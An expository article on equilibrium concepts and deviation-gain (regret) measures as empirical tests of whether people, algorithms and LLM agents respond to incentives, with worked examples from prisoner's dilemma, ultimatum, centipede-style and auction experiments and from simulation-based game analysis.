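# Equilibrium Concepts as Empirical Tests of Whether Agents Respond to Incentives

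## Games, best responses and what an equilibrium test assumes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no participant could gain by changing its own choice alone. Theorists use the concept to work out what rational players would do. Researchers also use it as an empirical test. They observe people, firms, learning algorithms or language models playing a game with known payoffs, and check whether any player could have done better by acting differently while the others' choices stayed the same.

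A game has a set of players, or agents, each with a set of available actions and a payoff for every possible outcome. The payoff is a number, specified by the tester, that represents how good the outcome is for that agent. It may be money, points or profit. A profile is one choice for each agent, so a game between two agents with two actions each has four profiles.

### The prisoner's dilemma, cell by cell

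In the best-known game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, uses the payoffs below, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A best response is an action that gives an agent its highest payoff, given what the others do. Defecting is therefore Row's best response whether Column cooperates or defects. An action that is the best response to everything the others might do is called a dominant action. Column faces the same payoffs, so defecting is dominant for both players.

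The researcher tests a profile by looking at unilateral deviations, in which one agent changes its behaviour and everyone else keeps theirs. If each player has only two actions, each has one possible deviation.

| Profile | If Row alone switches | If Column alone switches | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 becomes 5 | 3 becomes 5 | No |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | 0 becomes 1 | 5 becomes 3 | No |
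| Row defects, Column cooperates | 5 becomes 3 | 0 becomes 1 | No |
| Both defect | 1 becomes 0 | 1 becomes 0 | Yes |

Only mutual defection passes the equilibrium test. In the two cells where one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector has chosen a best response and the cooperator has not, but this difference is lost if the result is recorded only as a failure for the profile. The test also leaves out joint changes. If both players switched from defecting to cooperating, each player's payoff would rise from 1 to 3, but neither can bring that about alone, so an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone in it.

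The check is practical because it reduces a problem about several agents to a problem about one. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, points out that once the others' behaviour is fixed, the remaining agent only has to choose the option that maximises its payoff. Smith also claims that all testable hypotheses in economics come from the conditions for such a maximum.

### The condition in symbols

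Write *s* for a profile, sᵢ for agent i's part of it, s₋ᵢ for what everyone else does, and uᵢ for agent i's payoff. The profile is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), for every agent i and every alternative tᵢ open to that agent.

The left side is the agent's payoff, and the right side is the payoff it would get if it alone switched to tᵢ. The inequality is weak, so an agent may have another option that gives the same payoff.

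Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated the equilibrium condition for mixed strategies. A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities, and its payoff is the average weighted by those probabilities. Always defecting is the special case in which one action has probability one. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may mix. He also noted that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy, one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do.

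In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Cooperating earns Row 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. The difference is 1 + q. Row forgoes that difference only when it cooperates, so always defecting would add p(1 + q) to its average payoff. If both players choose by tossing a fair coin, each could gain 0.75 by always defecting instead. The gain is zero only when *p* is zero, so mixing cannot produce a second equilibrium in this game.

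Real agents slip, and a test that demands a gain of exactly zero will fail nearly all of them. An approximate equilibrium allows for this:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε, again for every agent and every alternative.

In an epsilon-equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small stated amount, epsilon, by changing only its own behaviour. Two players who each cooperate by accident 2 percent of the time could each gain about 0.02 by stopping, so they pass the test if epsilon is 0.05 and fail if it is 0.01. The tester has to choose epsilon, and should base it on the size of the payoffs.

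### Prediction and yardstick

Agents might reach an equilibrium by reasoning or by trial and error. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an announcement test, which an equilibrium passes because no player would want to reconsider if all players declared their strategies at once. An equilibrium is therefore natural advice to give a group, and a natural prediction for players who can work out that advice themselves. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, recalls that Nash's doctoral thesis already contained a "mass-action" reading, in which individuals from large populations meet repeatedly at random and choose in light of past play. These individuals may know little about the game, but their trial and error could still settle at an equilibrium.

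As a prediction, Nash equilibrium can be wrong. It can also be incomplete, because many games have several equilibria. One of Nash's examples has two in pure strategies, with payoffs of (1, 2) and (2, 1), and a third in mixed strategies. Nash remarked in passing that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the (1, 2) equilibrium, but the equilibrium condition does not explain this tendency.

The other use of equilibrium is as a benchmark. The researcher computes it to compare with agents' behaviour, without claiming that agents will reach it. Holt and Roth defend the concept for this use even where it predicts badly, because a gap between equilibrium and behaviour shows where individual incentives conflict with some other motive.

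Both uses go back to the first experiments. The mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran what became the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in January 1950. According to Holt and Roth, they meant to show that equilibrium need not predict behaviour well, and their players often managed to cooperate. Later laboratory experiments found many more departures from equilibrium; *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites examples from 1960 to 1992. Economists also applied the condition outside the laboratory to firms, whose prices and bids are recorded but whose costs outsiders can seldom see. Researchers began using learning algorithms partly to model human players. *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, for example, models human play with Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's value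 from experience. Researchers also study algorithms as players themselves, for instance where software sets prices. The newest subjects are LLM agents, large language models that receive a situation in text and choose actions in it. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, list earlier studies in which such agents failed to play best responses, cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma, and colluded on prices.

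Manoranjan and Gaikwad treat Nash equilibrium as an "operational diagnostic" of whether behaviour fits the incentives, not whether it is desirable. They argue that if agents reason over payoffs, their joint actions will satisfy the equilibrium condition. This inference needs a further premise about expectations. In Nash's example with several equilibria, suppose that each player expects the equilibrium it prefers and plays its part in it. Both players have reasoned over payoffs and chosen a best response to what they expected, but their joint actions are not an equilibrium and give them payoffs of −4 and −1.

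### Three assumptions in one test

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, split the equilibrium condition into two parts: players' choices are best responses to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct. They nickname the two "no mistakes" and "no surprises". An empirical test adds a third assumption, that the payoffs in the tester's table are the ones the agent cares about. Every equilibrium test therefore assumes three things together:

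- the payoffs are the agent's own;
- its beliefs about the others are right;
- it picks the best action, given both.

The payoff assumption is the easiest to underrate, because experimenters usually control money and people also care about other things. Camerer discusses a simple form in which a player adds to its own payoff some fraction *a* of the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating against a cooperator is then worth 3 + 3*a*, and defecting is still worth 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*. Once *a* exceeds two-thirds, cooperating is the dominant action. Two such players who cooperate are at an equilibrium of the game they are playing, but a tester who looks only at the money payoffs will record two mistakes. As Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017) observe in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*,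 telling people the material payoffs does not tell them one another's preferences, so the players may not know which game they are in either.

Correct beliefs are a demanding assumption for players who meet only once. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) summarises Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger's sufficient conditions for equilibrium. With two players, if each knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other is rational, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With more than two, the result requires the beliefs to be common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and to derive from shared initial beliefs. These conditions are not necessary, and players with long experience of a game may reach equilibrium without them. But they suggest why equilibrium is hard to find in a first encounter.

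The assumption that players make the best choice is false in chess, though it seems harmless in a game with four cells. As Weibull notes, chess players want to win, but no human knows the best move from every position.

The ultimatum game provides an example of a failed test. In a small version that Weibull discusses, a proposer divides 100 dollars by either splitting it evenly, which takes effect automatically, or offering the responder 10 dollars and keeping 90. The responder can accept or reject the 10 dollars, and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. If both players care only about their own money, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for the proposer to offer 10 dollars and the responder to accept. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player would also act in its own interest at points that play may never reach. Early experimenters expected this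 outcome, but in experiments of this kind many proposers offer a sizeable share instead.

Weibull counts five hypotheses behind the failed prediction: the responder prefers 10 dollars to nothing, the responder acts on that preference, the proposer knows both of these things, the proposer prefers 90 dollars to 50, and the proposer acts accordingly. The data reject the five jointly but don't show which is false. A proposer who offers 50 may be generous, may expect a lower offer to be rejected, or may not have thought it through, and the offer looks the same in each case.

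The proposer could reasonably expect the greedy offer to be rejected. Camerer reports that responders reject offers below 20 percent about half the time, though this rate comes from ultimatum games in general and responders may behave differently in this small version. At that rate, the greedy offer earns the proposer 45 dollars on average, against 50 for the even split, so a proposer who cares only about money should offer half. If responders do prefer to reject the greedy offer, the even split is the subgame-perfect outcome, and observing it is evidence for equilibrium rather than against it.

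Even a careful survey of how people value each sum of money would not determine the payoffs. Weibull cites experiments by Armin Falk and colleagues in which whether responders rejected an uneven offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The same 10 dollars is worth less to some responders when the alternative was 50 dollars than when it was nothing.

Games with a dominant action avoid one of these difficulties. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about the listed payoffs should defect whatever it believes the other will do. Wrong beliefs therefore cannot explain cooperation by themselves. The likelier explanations are that the player cares about something other than the listed payoffs or failed to choose its best action. Defection is still ambiguous because, as Camerer notes, both a self-interested player and an envious one would defect.

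### Being at an equilibrium and responding to incentives

An incentive response is a change in an agent's behaviour, caused by a change in its payoffs, in the direction that raises its payoff. An equilibrium test covers only one strategy profile in one game, so an agent can pass it without responding to incentives. For example, an agent that defects in every game will pass the test in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would still defect if the payoff from cooperating were ten times as large.

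Manoranjan and Gaikwad tested Llama-8B, a small language model, in four-player games about environmental policy. When the agents had no role descriptions and joint environmental action was the equilibrium, they reached it in 93 to 98 percent of runs, but they never reached the equilibrium when it was the polluting profile. Someone who saw only the first set of games would have concluded that the model understood its incentives very well.

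People often respond to incentives without reaching equilibrium. Camerer reports that proposers in ultimatum games typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the money. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, the average offer falls to 20 to 30 percent. Low offers are more profitable without the threat of rejection, and proposers as a group respond by offering less. Yet a dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, so most of them are still some way from equilibrium on the money payoffs. They fail a plain Nash test of the dictator game, and their response to the incentive is visible only when the two games are compared. Quantal response equilibrium allows for this kind of partial response, because it assumes that agents choose better actions more often but not always.

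## Measuring what an agent could gain by changing its own action

A dictator who gives away a quarter of the money fails a Nash test on the money payoffs, and so does one who gives away a single cent. The deviation gain tells them apart. It measures the most an agent could add to its payoff by changing only its own behaviour, which with 100 dollars to divide is 25 dollars for the first dictator and one cent for the second. In the notation of the equilibrium condition, agent i's deviation gain at the profile *s* is

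gᵢ(s) = max uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where the maximum runs over every alternative tᵢ open to the agent.

The gain is never negative, because carrying on as before is one of the alternatives. It is zero for every agent at a Nash equilibrium and nowhere else. To describe a whole profile with one number, researchers take either the largest gain of any agent or the sum:

G(s) = g₁(s) + g₂(s) + … + gₙ(s).

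The largest gain any agent could get by changing its own action is the smallest epsilon at which the profile is an approximate equilibrium. The sum of the agents' gains also rises when several agents could each do better. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call the deviation gain "regret". Other researchers use that word for what an agent would have earned over a whole sequence of play by following a different rule.

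In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins what the other loses, so the players' actual payoffs cancel when their deviation gains are added. The sum equals the total that best responses to each player's strategy would earn. Researchers call this total, or half of it, the exploitability of the pair of strategies. Suppose two people play matching pennies for a dollar a round and both show heads 60 percent of the time. An opponent who knew this could win an average of 20 cents a round from either of them, so the deviation gains sum to 40 cents a round.

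### The calculation in five steps

To find an agent's deviation gain from data, the tester has to:

1. obtain the payoffs for every outcome that matters;
2. estimate how the other agents play, usually from their recorded choices;
3. compute which alternative earns the most against that play;
4. subtract what the agent actually earned;
5. scale the result by the stakes.

For example, David Levine's 2012 book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes an experiment that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published in 1992. Two players take turns choosing whether to grab a pile of money or pass. Each pass doubles the pile, and whoever grabs it gets 80 percent.

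| Move | Who moves | If that player grabs, the first and second players get | Share who grabbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First player | $0.40, $0.10 | 8% |
| 2 | Second player | $0.20, $0.80 | 49% |
| 3 | First player | $1.60, $0.40 | 75% |
| 4 | Second player | $0.80, $3.20 | 82% |
| No grab | | $6.40, $1.60 | |

If both players care only about their own money, the first player grabs at once in every Nash equilibrium. Only 8 percent did, so by that standard the prediction failed almost completely.

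The table supplies the first two steps. For the third, the first player has three plans. Grabbing at once earns $0.40. Passing and then grabbing at move 3 earns $0.20 if the second player grabs first, which happens 49 percent of the time, and $1.60 otherwise, for an average of $0.91. Passing both times earns an average of $1.02, because 18 percent of the second players who reach the last move pass, leaving the first player with $6.40. The best plan is therefore to keep passing. First players earned about $0.90, so their deviation gain is $0.12. For second players, the same calculation gives a best plan worth $1.02 (pass, then grab at move 4), average earnings of $0.85 and a gain of $0.17. They erred by grabbing too early, which is the opposite of the error that the equilibrium suggests.

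The last step is to choose what to compare the loss with. Twelve cents is 2 percent of the game's largest prize, $6.40, and 12 percent of what the best plan would have earned. The second figure is more informative because no first player could count on winning the largest prize. A first player who ignored the payoffs and picked one of the three plans at random would earn $0.78, so real first players gained about half of what they could have gained over random choice. Second players gained only about a fifth of what they could have. Losses of 12 and 17 cents seem small partly because it was hard to lose much in this game.

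### Attainment rates and how they compound

Many studies instead report equilibrium attainment, the share of runs in which the joint outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Attainment is easy to compute because the tester only needs to know which outcomes are equilibria. But the rate depends heavily on the number of agents. If four agents each independently play their equilibrium action 90 percent of the time, all four do so in 66 percent of runs (0.9⁴). With ten such agents, the joint rate is 35 percent, even though each agent still plays its equilibrium action just as often.

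By the same arithmetic, a low joint rate can occur even when each agent plays the equilibrium action most of the time. One experiment with four agents produced a joint rate of 16.6 percent. The fourth root of 0.166 is 0.64, so four independent agents would produce that rate if each played the equilibrium action 64 percent of the time. If each agent instead chose between two actions by tossing a coin, the four would reach any given profile in about 6 percent of runs.

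This conversion relies on the assumption that the agents make errors independently. Four copies of one language model that read similar prompts may well make the same mistake in the same run. If their errors always coincided, a joint rate of 16.6 percent would mean an individual rate of 16.6 percent. If exactly one agent went wrong in every failed run, the individual rate would average 79 percent. The joint rate is compatible with any average individual rate between these two, so a study should report how often each agent played its part as well as how often they all did.

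A larger problem with attainment is that an equilibrium action is a best response only if the others play their parts too. In McKelvey and Palfrey's game, the equilibrium action for the first player is to grab immediately. Against the second players in that experiment, this was the worst of the three plans and earned $0.62 less than passing throughout. A tester who counts equilibrium actions would therefore give the highest marks to the players who responded worst to their actual incentives. Games with a dominant action, such as the prisoner's dilemma, avoid this problem.

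Attainment also ignores the size of errors. An agent whose action earns a fraction of a cent less than the best action lowers the rate as much as one that forgoes everything it could have earned. Economists debated this point at length for auctions.

### Should errors be measured in bids or in money?

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. Participants in laboratory versions tend to bid more than the Nash equilibrium predicts for risk-neutral bidders, who maximise their average profit. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, objected that researchers had measured this error as the gap between actual and predicted bids, when it is more natural to measure how much expected payoff the bidders gave up. He concluded that, on that measure, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple equilibrium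 models.

An auction with two bidders shows how far apart the two measures can be. Each bidder knows how much the object is worth to itself, a value *v* that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but doesn't know the other's value. In equilibrium each bids half its value. Suppose the rival does this. The rival's bids are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of *b* beats the rival with probability 2b, and the bidder's expected profit is

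2b(v − b), for bids up to 0.5.

Expected profit, 2b(v − b), is highest at b = v/2, where it equals 0.5v². A bidder who offers 0.6v, which is 20 percent too much, has an expected profit of 2 × 0.6v × 0.4v, or 0.48v², only 4 percent less. Bidders who offer more win more often but pay more for each win, and these two effects almost cancel near the best bid. Bidding too high by a fraction *x* lowers expected profit by a fraction x², so a bid 10 percent too high lowers it by 1 percent.

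If values range from $0 to $10, a bidder with a value of $5 should bid $2.50, which wins half the time and earns $1.25 on average. A bid of $3.00 wins 60 percent of the time and earns $1.20 on average. Few people would notice the five-cent difference, particularly since the outcome of any one auction depends mostly on luck.

The loss is 4 percent for values up to about 0.83. Above that, 0.6v is higher than any bid the rival would make, so the bidder pays extra without improving its chances. At a value of 1, the loss reaches 20 percent. The bidders with the highest values therefore make the most expensive errors, and they are also the most likely to win.

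The *American Economic Review* published several replies in 1992, including one by Merlo and Schotter (1992) and one by John Kagel and Alvin Roth. The reply that bears most directly on the deviation gain came from Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose experiments Harrison had criticised. They objected in part that Harrison had calculated losses in expected utility, which has no natural scale. If a tester multiplies all of a person's utilities by a thousand, the new numbers describe the same preferences, but the loss is a thousand times as large. A loss of utility therefore can't be called small in itself. The objection is fair, but scaling partly answers it. If the tester divides the loss by another difference in utility, such as the gap between bidding well and not bidding at all, the arbitrary multiplier cancels. The yes-or-no test avoids the problem, since multiplying the utilities doesn't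 change which bid is best.

Cox and colleagues also objected that Harrison reported only median losses. A bidder whose value is in the middle of the range rarely wins, so it has little expected profit to lose. Suppose five bidders have values between $0 and $10, and each bids four-fifths of its value, as in the risk-neutral equilibrium. A bidder with a value of $5 wins only if all four rivals have lower values, which happens one time in sixteen, and then makes $1. It would therefore lose only about 6 cents in expected profit by bidding zero, while a bidder with a value of $9 would lose $1.18. The median loss reflects bidders like the first and doesn't show how much bidders like the second could lose. Daniel Friedman, whom Cox and colleagues quote, noted that by Harrison's reasoning the errors would look negligible even if four or more people bid at random between zero and their value.

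The sums were not trivial. In one series of experiments, Cox and colleagues calculated that risk-neutral bidding would have earned an average of $48.42 per experiment, while the subjects earned $22.48. In a five-bidder experiment with higher payoffs, the figures were $119.28 and $42.30. These differences would overstate the deviation gain if the theoretical profit assumes that everyone bids less, rather than one bidder alone. In the two-bidder auction, when both bidders offer 0.6v, each earns 20 percent less than in equilibrium. A bidder who changed only their own bid would recover a small part of that, because the rest of the shortfall comes from the rival's high bids. The deviation gain is 4 percent of what the bidder could earn by making that change.

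Cox and colleagues had better evidence from experiments that made errors more expensive. If people overbid because it costs them little, they should stop when it costs more. The experimenters tripled the winner's profit and found no significant effect on bids. Smith and Walker later used multipliers as high as 20, and bids stayed well above the risk-neutral level, with a slight but not significant rise.

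One explanation for the high bids is risk aversion, since a bidder who dislikes uncertainty will give up some profit for a better chance of winning. In the two-bidder example, a bidder whose utility is its profit raised to the power of two-thirds does best by bidding 0.6v. Its deviation gain is then 4 percent in money and zero in utility. Risk aversion can't fully explain overbidding, because people also bid more than their value in auctions where bidding the true value is a dominant action and attitudes to risk make no difference. Cox and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake. They tested a model that includes this enjoyment by adding a bonus for winning, or charging the winner a fee, in auctions against simulated rivals. Bids moved as the model predicted in 35 of 45 cases.

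The small losses from errors did affect behavior in other ways. Some bidders whose values were below a fifth of the maximum value bid almost nothing, or bid at least as much as the object was worth to them, apparently because they didn't take seriously an auction they would probably lose. Kagel and Roth found that bids deviated proportionally less from the prediction when values were higher. In bargaining experiments by Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker in 1960, outcomes varied much less when the experimenters increased the cost of missing the predicted outcome. (Quantal response equilibrium builds this pattern into the equilibrium itself.) So low costs seem to explain much of the scatter in people's choices, but they don't explain why auction bids are consistently too high. Recording both the bids and the money lost would show a tester this consistent overbidding and how little reason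 the bidders had to correct it.

### Losses that players had no way of noticing

Players sometimes cannot see that they would gain a lot by changing their own action. Levine gives the example of Best Shot, a game in which two players take turns contributing to a common good and only the larger contribution counts. A contribution of $3.28 is worth $3.70 to each player, so a first mover who pays it gains $0.42. If she pays nothing and the second mover then finds it worthwhile to pay $3.28, she gains the full $3.70.

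Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth ran a version in which players knew only their own payoffs. In most matches one player paid $3.28 and the other paid nothing, and in more than half of those, the first mover paid. If her opponent would have paid instead, she was giving up $3.28 a match, almost eight times what she earned. But a second mover who sees that somebody has already paid contributes nothing, so a first mover who pays every time never finds out what would happen if she didn't.

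Fudenberg and Levine (1993) called this kind of situation a self-confirming equilibrium. No player sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, but a player may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise in play. *Learning and Equilibrium* (2009) explains that experience may not correct these errors, because learning can settle at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium when players don't observe each other's full strategies.

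The tester faces the same obstacle in the second step of the calculation. If every first mover contributes, the data don't show how second movers respond to a contribution of zero, so the gain from deviating could be zero or $3.28. The tester can learn their response only if some first movers contributed nothing, or if someone asks the second movers what they would do.

Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, used this idea to bound players' losses in three experiments. They supposed that play comes to resemble an equilibrium because players learn about their opponents. An action might then be a mistake given how opponents behave, but still be the best choice given what the player could observe. They found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes between $2 and $30.

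McKelvey and Palfrey's grabbing game shows how a tester can separate losses that players knowingly accept from losses they may not know about. A second player who passes at the last move knowingly gives up $1.60, since nobody moves afterwards. Such choices account for about 3 cents of the second players' average loss of 17 cents, and they are evidence that some players care about more than their own money. The other 14 cents come from second players who grabbed at move 2, when they would have earned more on average by waiting. This part of the loss may only reflect a lack of information, because someone who always grabs at move 2 never sees what first players do at move 3.

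For the ultimatum game, Levine reports that the 1997 paper found losses of $0.99 per player from a $10 stake. This is above the paper's own summary range, perhaps because the two figures count different losses. Proposers who misjudged the chance of rejection lost most of the money, rather than responders who turned money down. Many proposers offered $5.00 when the prediction was 5 cents, but the players lost about a tenth of the stake. Levine argues that the prediction should be judged by payoffs, and that the test of Nash equilibrium should be whether epsilon is small, not whether play looks like an equilibrium.

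Levine acknowledges that, under this standard, a small epsilon can be consistent with very different outcomes. He notes that with epsilon at $0.99, the ultimatum game has an approximate equilibrium in which half the offers are $5.00 and another in which every offer is 5 cents. Fudenberg and Levine found only one experiment of the three in which small losses also implied a narrow range of outcomes. Levine counts Best Shot and competitive bidding among the games with narrow predictions, and the ultimatum game among those with broad ones.

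The difference is in how errors that barely hurt the player who makes them affect everyone else. A responder who rejects an offer of 5 cents loses only 5 cents, but if enough responders are willing to do that, the proposer's best offer rises by dollars. In Levine and Palfrey's voting experiment, individual voters were about as erratic as people in other experiments, but their errors partly cancelled. When some people voted although it wasn't worth their while, others had less reason to vote, so total turnout stayed close to the equilibrium prediction.

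An average loss also doesn't show how losses are distributed among players. Levine points out that a given epsilon could mean that every player regularly earns a little less than possible or that a few players occasionally earn much less. For example, the average loss is 10 cents if every player loses 10 cents or if one player in a hundred loses $10. A small average is therefore weak evidence about any particular agent, and the tester should also look at the distribution of losses.

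### Games that exist only as simulations

So far the payoffs have come from a table that the experimenter wrote. Nobody can write such a table for an electronic market or a supply chain, but a researcher may be able to estimate one with a simulator. Wellman and colleagues survey this approach, called empirical game-theoretic analysis. The researcher chooses a manageable set of strategies, simulates combinations of them many times, averages what each strategy earns in each combination, and looks for equilibria in the resulting table. One study of this kind helped explain why traders in a 2003 supply-chain competition kept making ruinous price cuts.

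Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders who compete for three goods in a series of first-price auctions. Each bidder works out how much the next good would add to the value of what it has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount: 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each distinct combination. These are some of the average payoffs to one bidder when the other two use the same fraction:

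| Both others bid | Payoff from 0.3 | Payoff from 0.5 | Payoff from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 0.3, nobody gains by switching, and Wellman and colleagues identify this as the only equilibrium in pure strategies. If all three bid 0.7, each could gain 7.9 by dropping to 0.5. If all three bid 0.5, each could gain only 0.1 by switching, about a quarter of a percent of the payoff, so this is very nearly an equilibrium. Yet each bidder earns 36.8 there, compared with 51.5 at the exact equilibrium. A test that tolerated deviation gains as small as 0.1 would accept both outcomes.

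A researcher can check one profile without the whole table, because the deviation gain depends only on that profile and the ones that differ from it by a single agent's choice. With ten agents and five strategies each, there are almost ten million profiles, but a pure profile has just 40 of these neighbours. Finding an equilibrium usually takes more work, and so does checking a mixed profile, because each agent's mixture multiplies the number of combinations to simulate.

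Each simulated payoff is an average over random runs, so the researcher also needs to know how accurate the estimated table is. If every payoff in it is within some margin of the truth, every deviation gain is within twice that margin, because the gain is the difference between two payoffs. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) uses this kind of reasoning to prove that, with enough samples, it is very likely that every equilibrium of the simulated game is an approximate equilibrium of the estimated one, and that approximate equilibria of the estimated game are approximate equilibria of the simulated one.

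Estimating payoffs accurately can take many samples. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest statistical bound that Areyan Viqueria and colleagues use, limits how far an average is likely to fall from its true value. In a game with three players and 27 profiles, it requires about 40,000 runs of each profile for 95 percent confidence that every estimated payoff is off by at most 1 percent of the full range of payoffs. The researchers add a second bound because Hoeffding's becomes impractical as games grow, and they found that their estimates were accurate more often than the theory guaranteed. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) offers similar guarantees for a method that needs fewer runs because it rules out profiles whose deviation gains are clearly too large.

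These guarantees cover only the simulator and the strategies that the researcher put into it. They don't extend to the real market, which the simulator may model badly.

### Untried deviations and lucky ones

Leaving out strategies can make the measured deviation gain smaller than the true one. In the sequential auction, a fraction of 0.3 beats 0.5 and 0.7 when the others bid 0.3. Wellman and colleagues also simulated 0.4, which earned 50.5 against two bidders at 0.3, less than the 51.5 that 0.3 earned. They didn't report a result for 0.2. Payoffs rise steadily as the fraction falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so an even lower fraction might do better. A bidder that planned ahead for the later auctions might do better than any fixed fraction. The measured gain at the equilibrium is zero, but the true gain could be larger.

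Noise in the payoff estimates has the opposite effect. Suppose an agent has ten alternatives that are all exactly as good as its current action, so its true deviation gain is zero. The tester knows the agent's current payoff precisely, estimates the payoff of each alternative with a standard error of 1, and picks the highest estimate. On average that estimate will be about 1.5 too high, so the agent appears to be missing a gain of 1.5. With a hundred such alternatives, the apparent gain rises to about 2.5. An agent with many options can therefore look irrational merely because the estimates are noisy.

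The same problem affects the grabbing game. The best plan for a first player was to pass twice, but this depends on the fact that 18 percent of the second players who reached the last move passed. Only about 12 percent of games got that far. If the true passing rate at the last move were 14 percent, passing at move 3 would earn no more than grabbing. The first players' 12-cent deviation gain therefore depends partly on how generous a small number of people happened to be.

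The two biases don't cancel predictably, so the tester has to address both. To remove the bias from noise, the tester uses one batch of runs to choose the alternative that looks best and a fresh batch to measure what it earns. Luck in the first batch can still affect the choice, but it no longer inflates the measurement. In the example with ten equally good alternatives, the average measured gain falls from 1.5 to zero.

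Searching for an equilibrium creates a further bias, because the profile with the smallest estimated gain among many tends to be one whose gain is underestimated. New data help here too. In *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019) trained a neural network to predict the payoff from each possible deviation, used it to find candidate equilibria, and then ran new simulations close to each candidate before searching again. They used half of their simulation budget for this second stage. Because they had generated the test games, they could compute the true deviation gains, and their method found better approximate equilibria than earlier methods did.

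The tester can look for untried deviations by training a new agent to earn as much as it can while the other agents keep their behaviour fixed. Steve Phelps and colleagues did a version of this in 2006, using a genetic search to evolve a new trading strategy against the equilibrium of an estimated auction game. Researchers at DeepMind later generalised the idea into a procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It trains a strong response to the current equilibrium, adds that response to the set of strategies, solves the enlarged game and repeats.

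When training ends, the tester freezes the new strategy and measures it on fresh runs. If it earns more than the original agent did, the difference estimates a gain that was available to that agent. If it earns no more, either no better strategy existed or the training failed to find one, and this result alone can't distinguish the two. One check is to train the same learner against opponents with a deliberate weakness. If the learner fails to exploit that weakness too, its failure to improve on the original agent is only weak evidence that the agent was playing a best response.

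## Changing the payoffs and the description to see what behaviour follows

An agent that defects in every game passes the equilibrium test in the prisoner's dilemma without responding to the payoffs. An agent may also pass because someone told it to play a ruthless negotiator, or because it is a language model trained on many discussions of the game that describe defection as the rational choice. A tester who observes only one game can't distinguish these agents from one that would cooperate if cooperation had the higher payoff.

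To see whether behaviour follows the payoffs or the description, the tester has to change each one while keeping the other fixed, and compare how the agent behaves across the games. The description includes the story, the agent's role, the names of the actions and any instructions.

Write P(a | u, d) for the share of runs in which an agent chooses action *a* when the payoffs are *u* and the description is *d*. The two comparisons are then

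incentive response = P(a | u′, d) − P(a | u, d)

description effect = P(a | u, d′) − P(a | u, d)

where the new payoffs u′ make action *a* more attractive than it was under *u*. If an agent follows only the payoffs, its description effect is zero. If it follows only its role, its incentive response is zero. Both are differences between shares of runs, so the tester can compare their sizes when an agent shows some of each.

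### Choosing a change with a clear prediction

One of Manoranjan and Gaikwad's environmental games takes place during a debt crisis. An industrialist chooses between two actions, POLLUTE and CLEAN, while three other agents make choices of their own. Polluting is the industrialist's dominant action. Choosing CLEAN costs it 6.5 if all the others act green and 15.5 if none of them does. A tester could change the industrialist's payoffs in several ways without touching the story:

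| Change to the industrialist's payoffs | Effect of choosing CLEAN if all others act green | Effect if none does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loses 6.5 | Loses 15.5 | POLLUTE |
| Add 20 to every payoff | Loses 6.5 | Loses 15.5 | No change |
| Add 10 to CLEAN payoffs only | Gains 3.5 | Loses 5.5 | Depends on beliefs |
| Add 20 to CLEAN payoffs only | Gains 13.5 | Gains 4.5 | CLEAN |

Adding 20 to every payoff is a control. It changes the numbers but not the incentive, so an agent that then changes its choice is reacting to something else. Multiplying every payoff by ten is a similar control, which a tester of pricing agents can apply by changing the currency unit.

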